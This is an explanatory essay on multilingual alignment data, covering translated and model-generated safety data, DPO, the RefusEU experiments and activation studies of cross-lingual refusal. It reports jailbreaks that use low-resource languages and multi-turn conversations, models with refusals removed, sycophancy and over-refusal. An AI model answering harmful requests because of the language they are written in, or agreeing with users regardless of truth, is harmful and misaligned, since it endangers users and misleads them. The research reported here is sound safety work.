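# Multilingual and Cross-Cultural Alignment Data: Translation and Generation

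## What is alignment data, and why is most of it in English?

Alignment data is the set of examples that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers use alignment data to train the model to behave better. This data is tiny compared with the pretraining text and mostly in English, so developers who want a model to behave equally well in Thai, Hausa or Albanian need more examples in those languages. They usually machine-translate the English examples or have another model write new ones. Researchers disagree about how much quality each method loses and whose norms the resulting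 data reflects.

### Three kinds of example

The simplest kind of alignment data is an instruction paired with a good answer. The instruction might be "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty", and the answer might be a few plain sentences saying that rivers carry dissolved minerals into the sea, and the minerals stay behind when the water evaporates.

A preference pair is one prompt and two answers, with a label for the better answer. For example, someone might ask whether cooked rice keeps for a week in the fridge. One answer is yes, and the other is to eat it within a day or so because some bacteria survive cooking. A person (or another model) then marks the cautious answer as better.

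Safety examples pair a harmful request with a safe answer. For example, someone asks how to read a former partner's private messages, and the answer declines and offers help with closing shared accounts instead. Developers often store these examples as preference pairs too, with the refusal as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset of such pairs for 12 European languages.

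Alignment datasets can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The training sets held about 13,000 prompts with answers and 33,000 with rankings, and the prompts were mostly in English. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although these were very rare in its data, so some of the training carries over. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

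### How the examples change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. SFT raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of the example answer, given the prompt. The model picks up whatever the answer contains, including its facts, tone, length and, if a machine translated it, the stilted wording left by translation.

Preference pairs need a different method. The procedure behind InstructGPT first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against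 a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. With $y_w$ as the better answer and $y_l$ as the worse, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy (usually the model after SFT), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the training holds the model to the copy.

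Before the first training step, the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the model's implied probability that a reader prefers the better answer is $\sigma(0)$, or 50 percent. If $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the expression in brackets becomes $\log 4$ and the implied probability rises to 80 percent. Training puts the most weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

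The formula is the same for every language, but what the model learns from it depends on how the two answers differ. If every better answer in a Swahili dataset were fluent and every worse one were clumsy machine output, the model could lower its loss by learning fluency, even if the labels were meant to capture some other quality.

### Why safety needs two scores

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. With thousands of answers in a dozen languages, another model usually judges which ones are unsafe. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani ran two guard models (classifiers that mark text as safe or harmful) over every answer and had a third model settle the disagreements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, shows that some studies count every successful attack, some count distinct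 attack strategies and others grade severity, so attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable.

The opposite fault is over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, such as how to kill the weeds between paving stones. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0 percent, the best possible, and an over-refusal rate of 100 percent. A model that answers everything has the reverse. Ranking the two by attack success rate alone would put the model that refuses everything first, even though it is useless.

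Evaluators therefore put harmless prompts beside the harmful ones. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), for instance, includes 100 physical safety scenarios with a dangerous context and 100 with a safe one. Solanke describes a stricter benchmark, NESSiE, which gives a model credit only if it withholds what it should and also provides what it should on the matching task.

In RefusEU's training pairs, the better answer is always a refusal, because every prompt is harmful. This makes the preferred answer unambiguous, but none of the pairs reward answering a harmless question, so a developer needs other data for that.

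*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports evidence that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. This complicates safety measurement. A garbled reply to a request for bomb-making instructions lowers the attack success rate because it is not unsafe, but it doesn't show that safety training worked.

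### How much of the data is English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, released between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5 percent) were only in English and ten were only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French each had one single-language dataset, and the remaining 16 datasets covered English and at least one other language. One of those 16 used automatic translation from English to cover 106 languages. The other 143 datasets together covered 31 languages.

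Solanke's newer count, from April 2026, includes 195 safety benchmarks, of which 165, or about 85 percent, are English-only. I would not read the difference from the earlier count as a worsening trend, since the two lists have different inclusion rules and Solanke's is a single-author preprint. In both lists, roughly four in five or more benchmarks are English-only.

Both lists consist mainly of tests. Only 6 of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed contain model conversations made specifically for training. The figures therefore describe published safety work and are only indirect evidence of what companies train on.

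Alignment data is mostly in English for several reasons that reinforce one another. The people who first sent prompts to commercial models wrote mostly in English, and developers trained on those prompts. Researchers also reuse older datasets, which are mostly in English. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the same review, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones. *IndicGuard*, a 2026 paper on safety classifiers for Indian languages, describes the best-known guard models as primarily optimised for English and other high-resource settings, which makes data in other languages harder to filter and label.

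### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language has little usable digital text or labelled data. Some studies count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili is low-resource by that rule, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) puts it in the middle tier because developers looking for safety data will find more curated datasets in Swahili than in Hausa.

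The labels vary even more in other studies. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) classes Bulgarian as a medium-resource language, while Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani class Polish and Czech, which have more web text than Bulgarian, as low-resource. Within that low-resource group, they found that the standard Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 2.25 percent in Polish and 34.55 percent in Latvian. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore depends heavily on which ones a study includes.

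Languages with the fewest digital resources get the least alignment data, however that term is defined. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and sorted the languages in their datasets into six classes by digital resources. Nearly 90 percent of the datasets included a language from the class with the most resources, and 7.7 percent included one from the class with the fewest.

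### Three ways to fill the gap

People can write the data, which gives it natural language and local knowledge, but this is slow and costs money, and safety data requires paying people to read and write abusive text. Human-written data also tends to cover what is easy to collect. Onuoha and colleagues audited 25 single-language slices of datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. Most of the native Hausa and Swahili material came from Twitter, and neither language had any native data on self-harm or sexual content. Labels on native data were not always reliable either. One hate-speech dataset had a kappa (agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili, and the Kenyan slice of another had only 0.13.

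Machine translation of existing English data is the cheapest approach, and a developer can use it to cover a hundred languages, but quality drops more in some languages than in others. The same audit cites UbuntuGuard, a project that used identical steps for Hausa and Swahili. Its translated policy texts scored 93.30 for quality in Swahili but 66.37 in Hausa, which was below the project's threshold for acceptance. Since the steps were identical, the difference probably comes from how well the translation system handles each language.

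Models can also write the data in the target language. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani had a model generate over 100,000 harmful prompts per language. They kept only prompts that were in the right language and that both guard models marked as unsafe, and later removed pairs whose answers failed similar checks. A little over 4,000 pairs per language remained. This method takes a lot of computing and filtering, and the quality of the filtering depends on how well the guard models understand languages such as Latvian or Slovenian. A manual audit of 1,200 examples found every refusal valid, which is reassuring at least about the safe answers.

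In practice, projects combine these methods. RefusEU machine-translated its seed examples from Polish into the other languages, and the Aya initiative combined volunteer contributions, translation and synthetic data on a much larger scale.

### Language is not culture

All of these methods can produce correct sentences in a new language that don't suit the people who speak it. A flawless Japanese translation of an English answer about restaurant manners may still advise leaving a 20 percent tip, although diners in Japan do not normally tip. Safety research has a similar example in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English into Thai. *ThaiSafetyBench*, a 2026 benchmark of safety in Thai contexts, describes the translations as accurate but criticizes the set for overlooking cultural sensitivity.

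People who speak the same language can also belong to different cultures. French is spoken in Paris, Dakar and Montreal, and according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), about 7.5 million people speak Albanian across Albania, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Montenegro and the diaspora. Dataset papers often leave out such differences. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues had to count Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language, and do the same for regional varieties of English, because not every paper specified which variety it had tested. Better translation can correct poor Thai, but it cannot add a harm that is familiar in Thailand and missing from the English list.

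## Does safety training in English protect people who write in other languages?

Developers do most of their safety training in English and rely on it carrying over to other languages, but in 2023 it often did not. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in English and in other languages. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of the English requests and to nearly half of those in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Their best-known figure, about 79 percent, pools several low-resource languages and counts a request if any of them produced a harmful answer, so no single language reached it. The pooled rates for high- and mid-resource languages stayed below 15 percent.

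Two papers from 2024 found that models are less safe in low-resource languages, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. Deng and colleagues, who made the MultiJail prompts, studied both deliberate misuse and ordinary users who come across harmful content by accident, and found such content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shen and colleagues linked the weakness to pretraining data, which contains very little text in these languages.

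### What has changed since

On commercial models, the simplest form of this gap appears to have narrowed. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that single translated requests no longer work well as jailbreaks, but longer conversations do. Even in English, such conversations drew harmful responses at rates from 52.7 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 83.6 percent (GPT-4o-mini), so this weakness is not specific to low-resource languages. Both models date from 2024. Low success rates in low-resource languages can also partly reflect bad translation rather than safety. When human translators replaced machine translation in the same study, success rates rose by 28.6 percent in isiXhosa and 30.6 percent in isiZulu.

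A low harm rate can also mislead when a model understands a language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares harm rates in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin for six models. Aya 101's harm rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 0.28. GPT-4o Mini's harm rate rose from 18 percent in English to 41 percent in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's was about the same in all three languages.

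A later Gemini model did much worse in *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. The benchmark has only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer changes the rate by about seven points. A reply that isn't a refusal may also be useless to an attacker. The result is a reason to doubt that the gap has closed everywhere, but the test is too small to show how large the gap is.

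The laboratories' own reports add little evidence. The single-turn safety tests in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) were in English only. For Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reported minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but none of these is low-resource by the Common Crawl rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section on refusals by language, and its section on multilingual performance covers two tests of ability.

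### Small open models

The gap is still wide in the small models that anyone can download and adapt. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four of them on 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused all of the English prompts and 7 percent of the Somali ones. Gemma 2 had the highest refusal rate of the four in Somali, at 60 percent.

Safety training also covers milder faults, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user whether or not the user is right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models for it in 38 languages. They gave each model a prompt and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one not, and recorded which reply the model assigned the higher probability per token. All six models preferred the agreeing reply more often in languages that are nearly absent from instruction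 data, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages. The difference was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral ones.

Because the replies are fixed, a model's poor Khmer writing doesn't affect its score, but its poor Khmer reading still can. A model that understood nothing would still prefer one reply or the other, so part of the rise may come from poorer comprehension rather than weaker safety. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no penalty in the middle group of languages, which includes Hindi and Tamil. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the data and tokenizers (components that split text into pieces) that the models' developers built for such languages.

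### RefusEU: the same models, different mixes of languages

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of English safety training, because commercial developers don't publish which languages they trained on. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani controlled the mix of training languages in their experiments with RefusEU, which covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

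Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani generated harmful prompts by combining 14 crime categories with 10 writing styles. Llama 3.1 70B, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals, and a version of the same model with its refusals removed wrote the unsafe answers. The researchers kept a pair only if two guard models both rated the refusal safe and at least one rated the other answer unsafe. For each language, they kept 2,889 training pairs and set aside 1,400 test prompts.

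They started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had already modified to remove refusals. They trained each with DPO on four mixes of languages. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. "Higher six" means the languages from English to Portuguese in the list above, and "lower six" means those from Polish to Latvian.

| Training mix | Pairs | 8B, higher six | 8B, lower six | 70B, higher six | 70B, lower six |
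| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Higher six only | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Standard Llama, for comparison | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

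Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani conclude that training in English alone doesn't ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Their 70B results support this. English pairs repaired most of the damage in the lower six languages, but the rate was still 9.06 percent, compared with 0.77 percent after balanced training. In Slovenian, the rates were 19.80 and 1.47 percent. The order reverses on the 8B model, where the paper's figures show that the balanced mix had the highest overall average of the four, although its text says that balanced training gave the lowest rates on both models.

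The balanced mix also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so its advantage on the 70B model could come from the extra languages or from more training. The mix of six higher-resource languages has six times as many pairs as the English mix and still left 5.18 percent in the six lower-resource languages, which weakly suggests that pairs in the target languages matter in themselves. A run with 2,889 pairs spread over all twelve languages would have been a better test.

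Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani held the training set size constant in further runs on the 8B model, each using 2,889 pairs in one language. English training gave the lowest average attack success rate across all twelve test languages, at 2.5 percent, compared with about 21 percent after Latvian training. Even on Latvian prompts, the model trained in English had a lower attack success rate (6.16 percent) than the one trained in Latvian (8.07 percent).

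That result makes English-only training look better than it is, because a refusal counts as safe whatever language it is written in. After that training, the 8B model's share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The safest ready-made model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave unsafe replies at most 2 percent of the time in every language, but it almost always replied with the same English sentence. A stock English refusal to someone who asks about suicide in Latvian counts as safe by this measure. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which gpt-oss-20b, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A low rate of unsafe replies to criminal requests in European languages is weak evidence that a model will avoid such advice.

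The conclusion is also limited because these models had been trained to refuse before that behavior was removed. A few thousand English pairs may have restored refusals that the earlier training had spread across languages. The removal was also uneven, since the 8B model began with an attack success rate of 26.18 percent in German and 78.96 percent in Polish. The test set, like the training pairs, contains only harmful requests, so it can't detect over-refusal, and neither can the general-knowledge scores, which barely changed. The experiment shows that English pairs alone can leave large gaps in a large model's safety, but it doesn't establish that a balanced mix is better in general.

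### Why the protection fails

A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and still doesn't refuse. The answer looks the same in both cases, so two papers from 2026 examined the models' internal activations.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, worked with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 23 languages. Average refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9 percent in high-resource languages to 78.9 in medium-resource and 43.9 in low-resource ones. For each prompt $x$ they took the activation vector $h(x)$ at the last token in one layer of the model. They averaged these vectors over harmful prompts ($\mu_H$) and harmless ones ($\mu_N$) in ten high-resource languages, and defined

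$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

so that $s(x)$ is a harmfulness score. If low-resource prompts carried no trace of harm, the score would sort them no better than chance. It sorted them well. The chance that a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one was above 85 percent in most languages, including many where the model rarely refused.

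Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. Adding some of $v$ to the activations restored refusals in many of these languages, and the lower-resource ones needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues then built a small classifier that decides when to add $v$, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. In low-resource languages, the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 34 points to 54.5. A judge model scored the refusals, and it agreed with human labels on 92.5 percent of 600 audited examples.

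Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a gloomier conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, $r$, with the same difference in the target language, $d$, and calculated how much of the English signal survives:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r^\top d}{r^\top r} \times 100$$

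The share was below 10 percent in every combination of language and model except Swahili on a Llama model, where it was about 27 percent. Prompts in the other three languages mostly formed their own clusters, away from the unsafe English prompts. Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture made no consistent difference. On this account, most of the prompts never reach the region of the model that English safety training shaped.

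The two findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because one measures how accurately a direction sorts harmful from harmless prompts and the other measures how far apart the two groups lie. Suppose the groups lie 10 units apart on average in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, so that Hausa retains 10 percent of the separation. If Hausa prompts stray only about 0.3 units from their group averages, the direction still sorts nearly all of them correctly. Both sets of measurements are consistent with a weak signal that still separates the prompts. Oppong and colleagues themselves suggest that the models encode the concepts without passing them to the safety mechanism.

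Some of Oppong and colleagues' values are negative, such as −7.4 percent for Amharic on Llama. A negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with the good sorting that Aziz and colleagues report for Amharic on a Llama model. The discrepancy could come from the different prompts or layers used in the two papers, or from Oppong and colleagues taking their direction from English alone. Oppong and colleagues also did not measure the models' answers, so the link between a small retained share and compliance is untested. Aziz and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this question because they measured and changed refusals in the same models.

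If the harm signal is present but weak, a few dozen examples per language may be enough. But Aziz and colleagues accept that some languages and models will need new learning, and the audit of Hausa and Swahili datasets found little data to learn from.

### Transferring safety with little target-language data

One response is to make more data, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does with templates. Another is to change the training objective so that the model's behaviour in English guides its behaviour in other languages.

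Zhao and colleagues introduced reward-gap optimization in *MPO* (2025). The reward gap is how much more strongly a model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one, and in English it is usually large and dependable. MPO uses the model's internal gap as the training signal, whereas DPO relies on the quality of each translated pair. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MPO cut Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.68 to 12.44 percent, while DPO cut it to 19.53. DPO did better on Llama 3, so MPO's advantage isn't reliable. MPO mainly reduces the dependence on good translations. It still needs answer pairs, which Qin and colleagues price at $1,200 for their experiment.

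Consistency losses need no answers in the target language. Bu and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training loss that pushes the model's internal vectors for the same prompt in different languages to point the same way. If Oppong and colleagues are right that prompts in low-resource languages end up in the wrong place among those vectors, this is the most direct remedy. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this kind of loss improved safety across languages, but give no figure. Training still needs English answers, because matching other languages to English only helps if the model's English vectors lead to refusals.

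Self-distillation drops the answers altogether. Qin and colleagues use one model in two roles. The teacher sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali together with its English version, and an instruction $C$ to reason in English and reply in Bengali. The student sees only the Bengali. Training moves the student's prediction for each next token towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \, D\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

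Here $x$ is the request, $x_{\text{en}}$ its English version, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $L$ the answer's length and $D$ a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight $w_t$ is larger where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs from it. This tends to happen at the words that decide whether the answer is a refusal.

The training requests were only in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but the attack success rate in Swahili still fell from 69.52 to 4.13 percent on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test did not change. Giving the teacher ready-made refusals instead was much worse, and cut the knowledge score from 48.17 to 18.58. Qin and colleagues suspect that the model then learns a shortcut.

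On Qwen3-8B, the Swahili failure rate stayed at 63.81 percent with the better variant. Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as failures, and these made up 57.14 percentage points of the rate, while unsafe replies made up only 6.67. The model reasoned safely in English but then couldn't write the answer in Swahili. The method also depends on good translations of the requests and on a model that already refuses reliably in English.

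## What is lost when alignment data is machine-translated?

Many projects translate whole alignment examples, both the request and the answer. A translator can keep the meaning of every sentence in an example and still spoil it, because the answer also has to do what the request asks. Suppose an English dataset contains the instruction "Write a limerick about Thanksgiving", with this answer:

> A cautious old turkey named Clive  
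> Thought hard about staying alive;  
> He put on a coat  
> And a beard like a goat  
> And sat down to dinner at five.

A faithful German translation of an English limerick about a turkey might end its five lines with *Clive*, *bleiben*, *Mantel*, *Ziege* and *fünf*. None of these rhyme, so a model trained on the German version learns to write limericks as five unrhymed lines.

### The steps of a translation pipeline

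Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, used a judge model, backed by fixed rules, to decide how to treat each of the 51,760 examples in a cleaned version of Alpaca, a popular set of model-written instructions and answers. It sent 54.0 percent to the translator whole. In another 24.6 percent, it kept at least one part unchanged, such as a piece of code or a set of fixed labels. It marked the remaining 21.4 percent, including rhymes, spelling exercises and idioms, as tasks that translation would break. Another dataset would give different shares, and a model made these judgements, but translating all of Alpaca probably damages thousands of examples.

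Code and formulas need protection because an ordinary translation system may translate a programming keyword or field name and break the program. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), a Hindi study from NVIDIA, used Llama 3.1 405B as the translator and prompted it to copy code, web addresses, file paths, tables, formulas and markup unchanged and translate the rest. The model received each prompt or answer in one piece, which helps the sentences connect, whereas services such as Google Cloud Translation often work line by line.

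Translation systems need to be tested for each language, since the best one varies. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) rates systems from 1 to 5 on how well they keep the meaning and on the quality of the Wolof, and chooses Google Translate. It treats the resulting translations as imperfect but usable, and balances them with native and bilingual sources.

After translating, a project estimates the quality of each example, throws out the bad ones, and fine-tunes on the rest, usually together with English data.

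### What a quality estimator can detect

A newly translated example has no correct Hindi version to compare it with, so the quality estimator must rely on the English text and the translation alone. Some estimators are small models, trained on past human ratings, that turn the source and the translation into vectors and predict the rating a person would give. Other projects prompt a large language model to judge the translation.

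Paul and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to score each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiomaticity, terminology and handling of format, and kept only translations with full marks in every category. A second pass scored each Hindi answer against its Hindi prompt, because a question and an answer can both be translated well but no longer fit each other. The two passes removed about half the data.

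An earlier Hindi project, described in *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024), filtered by back-translation, which means translating the Hindi back into English and comparing the result with the original. The most literal translations pass this filter most easily, even when they are unidiomatic. A translator might render "thought hard" as *dachte hart nach*, where the usual German idiom is *scharf nachdenken* ("think sharply"). Translated back, the clumsy phrase gives "thought hard", which matches the original exactly. The ruined limerick would probably pass too, and might even rhyme again in English.

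A judge model that reads the German directly has a better chance of catching both faults, provided it handles German well and looks at the whole example. But it still compares a translation with its source, so a translation that preserves a factual error in the English answer should get full marks for accuracy. In the Hindi study, the judge preferred the translator's output to Google's, but the judge and the translator were both from the Llama 3.1 family. I expect related models to share some tendencies, so this preference is weak evidence of better Hindi.

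### Five ways to spoil a limerick

When a limerick is machine-translated into German, the most obvious loss is the rhyme. Translation also breaks other tasks that depend on the form of the words, such as writing exactly ten words, putting a list in alphabetical order or explaining a pun. Grammar exercises can fail without anyone noticing, because the translator corrects the mistake that the model is supposed to find. Sant and colleagues sent such examples to Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and instructed it to build an equivalent task in the target language, such as a new limerick in German.

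A new limerick would fix the rhyme but could still be about Thanksgiving. A dataset translated from English teaches a German model a good deal about American holidays and very little about carnival in Cologne. (Values can travel with the data in the same way as holidays.)

Politeness errors arise because English leaves out information the translator needs. "Could you write me a limerick?" doesn't show whether the speaker would use *du* or *Sie* in German, or which of three levels of "you" in Hindi. The translator has to pick a form without this information, and if it translates the request and the answer separately, it may pick a different form for each.

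Translation can also soften the harmful requests in safety data. If a request for a limerick mocking a classmate's weight becomes mild in translation, the refusal paired with it now answers a nearly harmless request, and a model trained on that pair learns to over-refuse. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) attributes this softening to the safety filters built into translation models, and reports that these models also mistranslate slang. Its remedy for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, starts with 20 example sentences, balanced between harmful and harmless, which people checked in three rounds. These are included in the translation model's prompt to show how harsh the output should be.

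Language models also often refuse to translate harmful text. Paul and colleagues therefore used a guard model to find the unsafe examples, about 5 percent of the data, and translated these with Google Cloud Translation, which doesn't refuse. This kept the examples, but the safety data came from the system whose translations they otherwise judged to be worse.

Translation can also add harm. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on Meta's translation system for about 200 languages, uses "added toxicity" to mean offensive words that appear only in the translation, because the system chose the wrong word or invented one. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shukla and others in which harms that depend on a combination of elements often changed meaning in translation.

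The fifth kind of damage is translationese. According to *Lost in Literalism* (2025), it occurs when a translator follows the source phrase by phrase and the result sounds unnatural to native speakers, as *dachte hart nach* does in German for "thought hard". Large language models do this despite being trained on vast amounts of natural text. Their translations become noticeably more natural when they are asked to refine them, so a second pass is an easy addition to a pipeline.

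Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models only on web text machine-translated into English from 24 languages, and compared them with a model trained on native English. With a gigabyte of training text, the native-English model preferred the grammatical sentence in 75.4 percent of test pairs, compared with 74.4 percent for the model trained on text translated from Swedish and 70.9 percent for the one trained on text translated from Arabic. So the source language affects what the model learns, and the effect is larger when its grammar is further from English. These models were pretrained from scratch, which exposes them to far more translated text than alignment data would, but Kunz also reports from earlier work that models fine-tuned on translated instructions have weaker preferences for idiomatic language.

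### Native against translated instructions

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared native data with translated data. They fine-tuned eight base models on examples that volunteers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and on the same number of English examples translated into that language by Google Translate or the language model Command R. The sets were small, with 3,854 examples in Spanish, 3,944 in Chinese and 423 in Russian.

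Training on native data gave clearly better results on XQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Llama 2 gave the exact answer 30.3 percent of the time after training on native data and about 21 percent of the time after training on either kind of translated data. On school mathematics and a translated multiple-choice exam, the kind of data made no consistent difference.

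To separate the effects of clumsy wording from those of missing local knowledge, Chen and colleagues translated native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back. The second translation should have added errors, but the content was still Chinese or Russian. On a Chinese knowledge exam, models trained on this data scored higher than models trained on data translated once from English in all ten comparisons. The Russian results were mixed. On this evidence, the choice of source data matters more than translation quality, at least for tests of local knowledge.

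Chen and colleagues also tried a learning rate a hundred times lower, so that each training step changed the model less. They conclude that this can close the gap on structured tests but not on tasks where the model writes text. Their XQuAD figures don't fully support that. At the low rate, the three versions of the data led to scores within a point of each other for each of the four larger models. For the largest, the score after training on Command R's translations rose from 28.5 to 33.6, and the score after native training fell from 36.5 to 33.4. The harm from translated data seems to depend partly on the learning rate.

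Newer evidence focuses more on repairing translated data than on replacing it. Sant and colleagues trained four small models in each of 50 European languages and regional varieties. Compared with no extra training, training on directly translated Alpaca lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test by 29.8 percent, while training on their repaired version raised it by 12.9 percent. Some of that improvement may come from better writing as well as preserved tasks, because an older system with 3.3 billion parameters did the direct translation, while Gemma 4 checked and edited everything in the repaired version.

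*LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs answers that people wrote in Luxembourgish with instructions in other languages. It reports better quality than machine-translated data, but describes only a potential for improving models. Another option is to translate prompts and then rewrite them, which *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports does much better than translation alone.

### Why translated tests hide the difference

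Most multilingual tests are translated from English. A model trained on translated data has already seen similar topics and wording, which gives it an advantage on these tests. Having people translate the test doesn't solve this, because the questions still come from the original exam. Chen and colleagues compared professional and ChatGPT translations of the American multiple-choice exam and found nearly identical scores.

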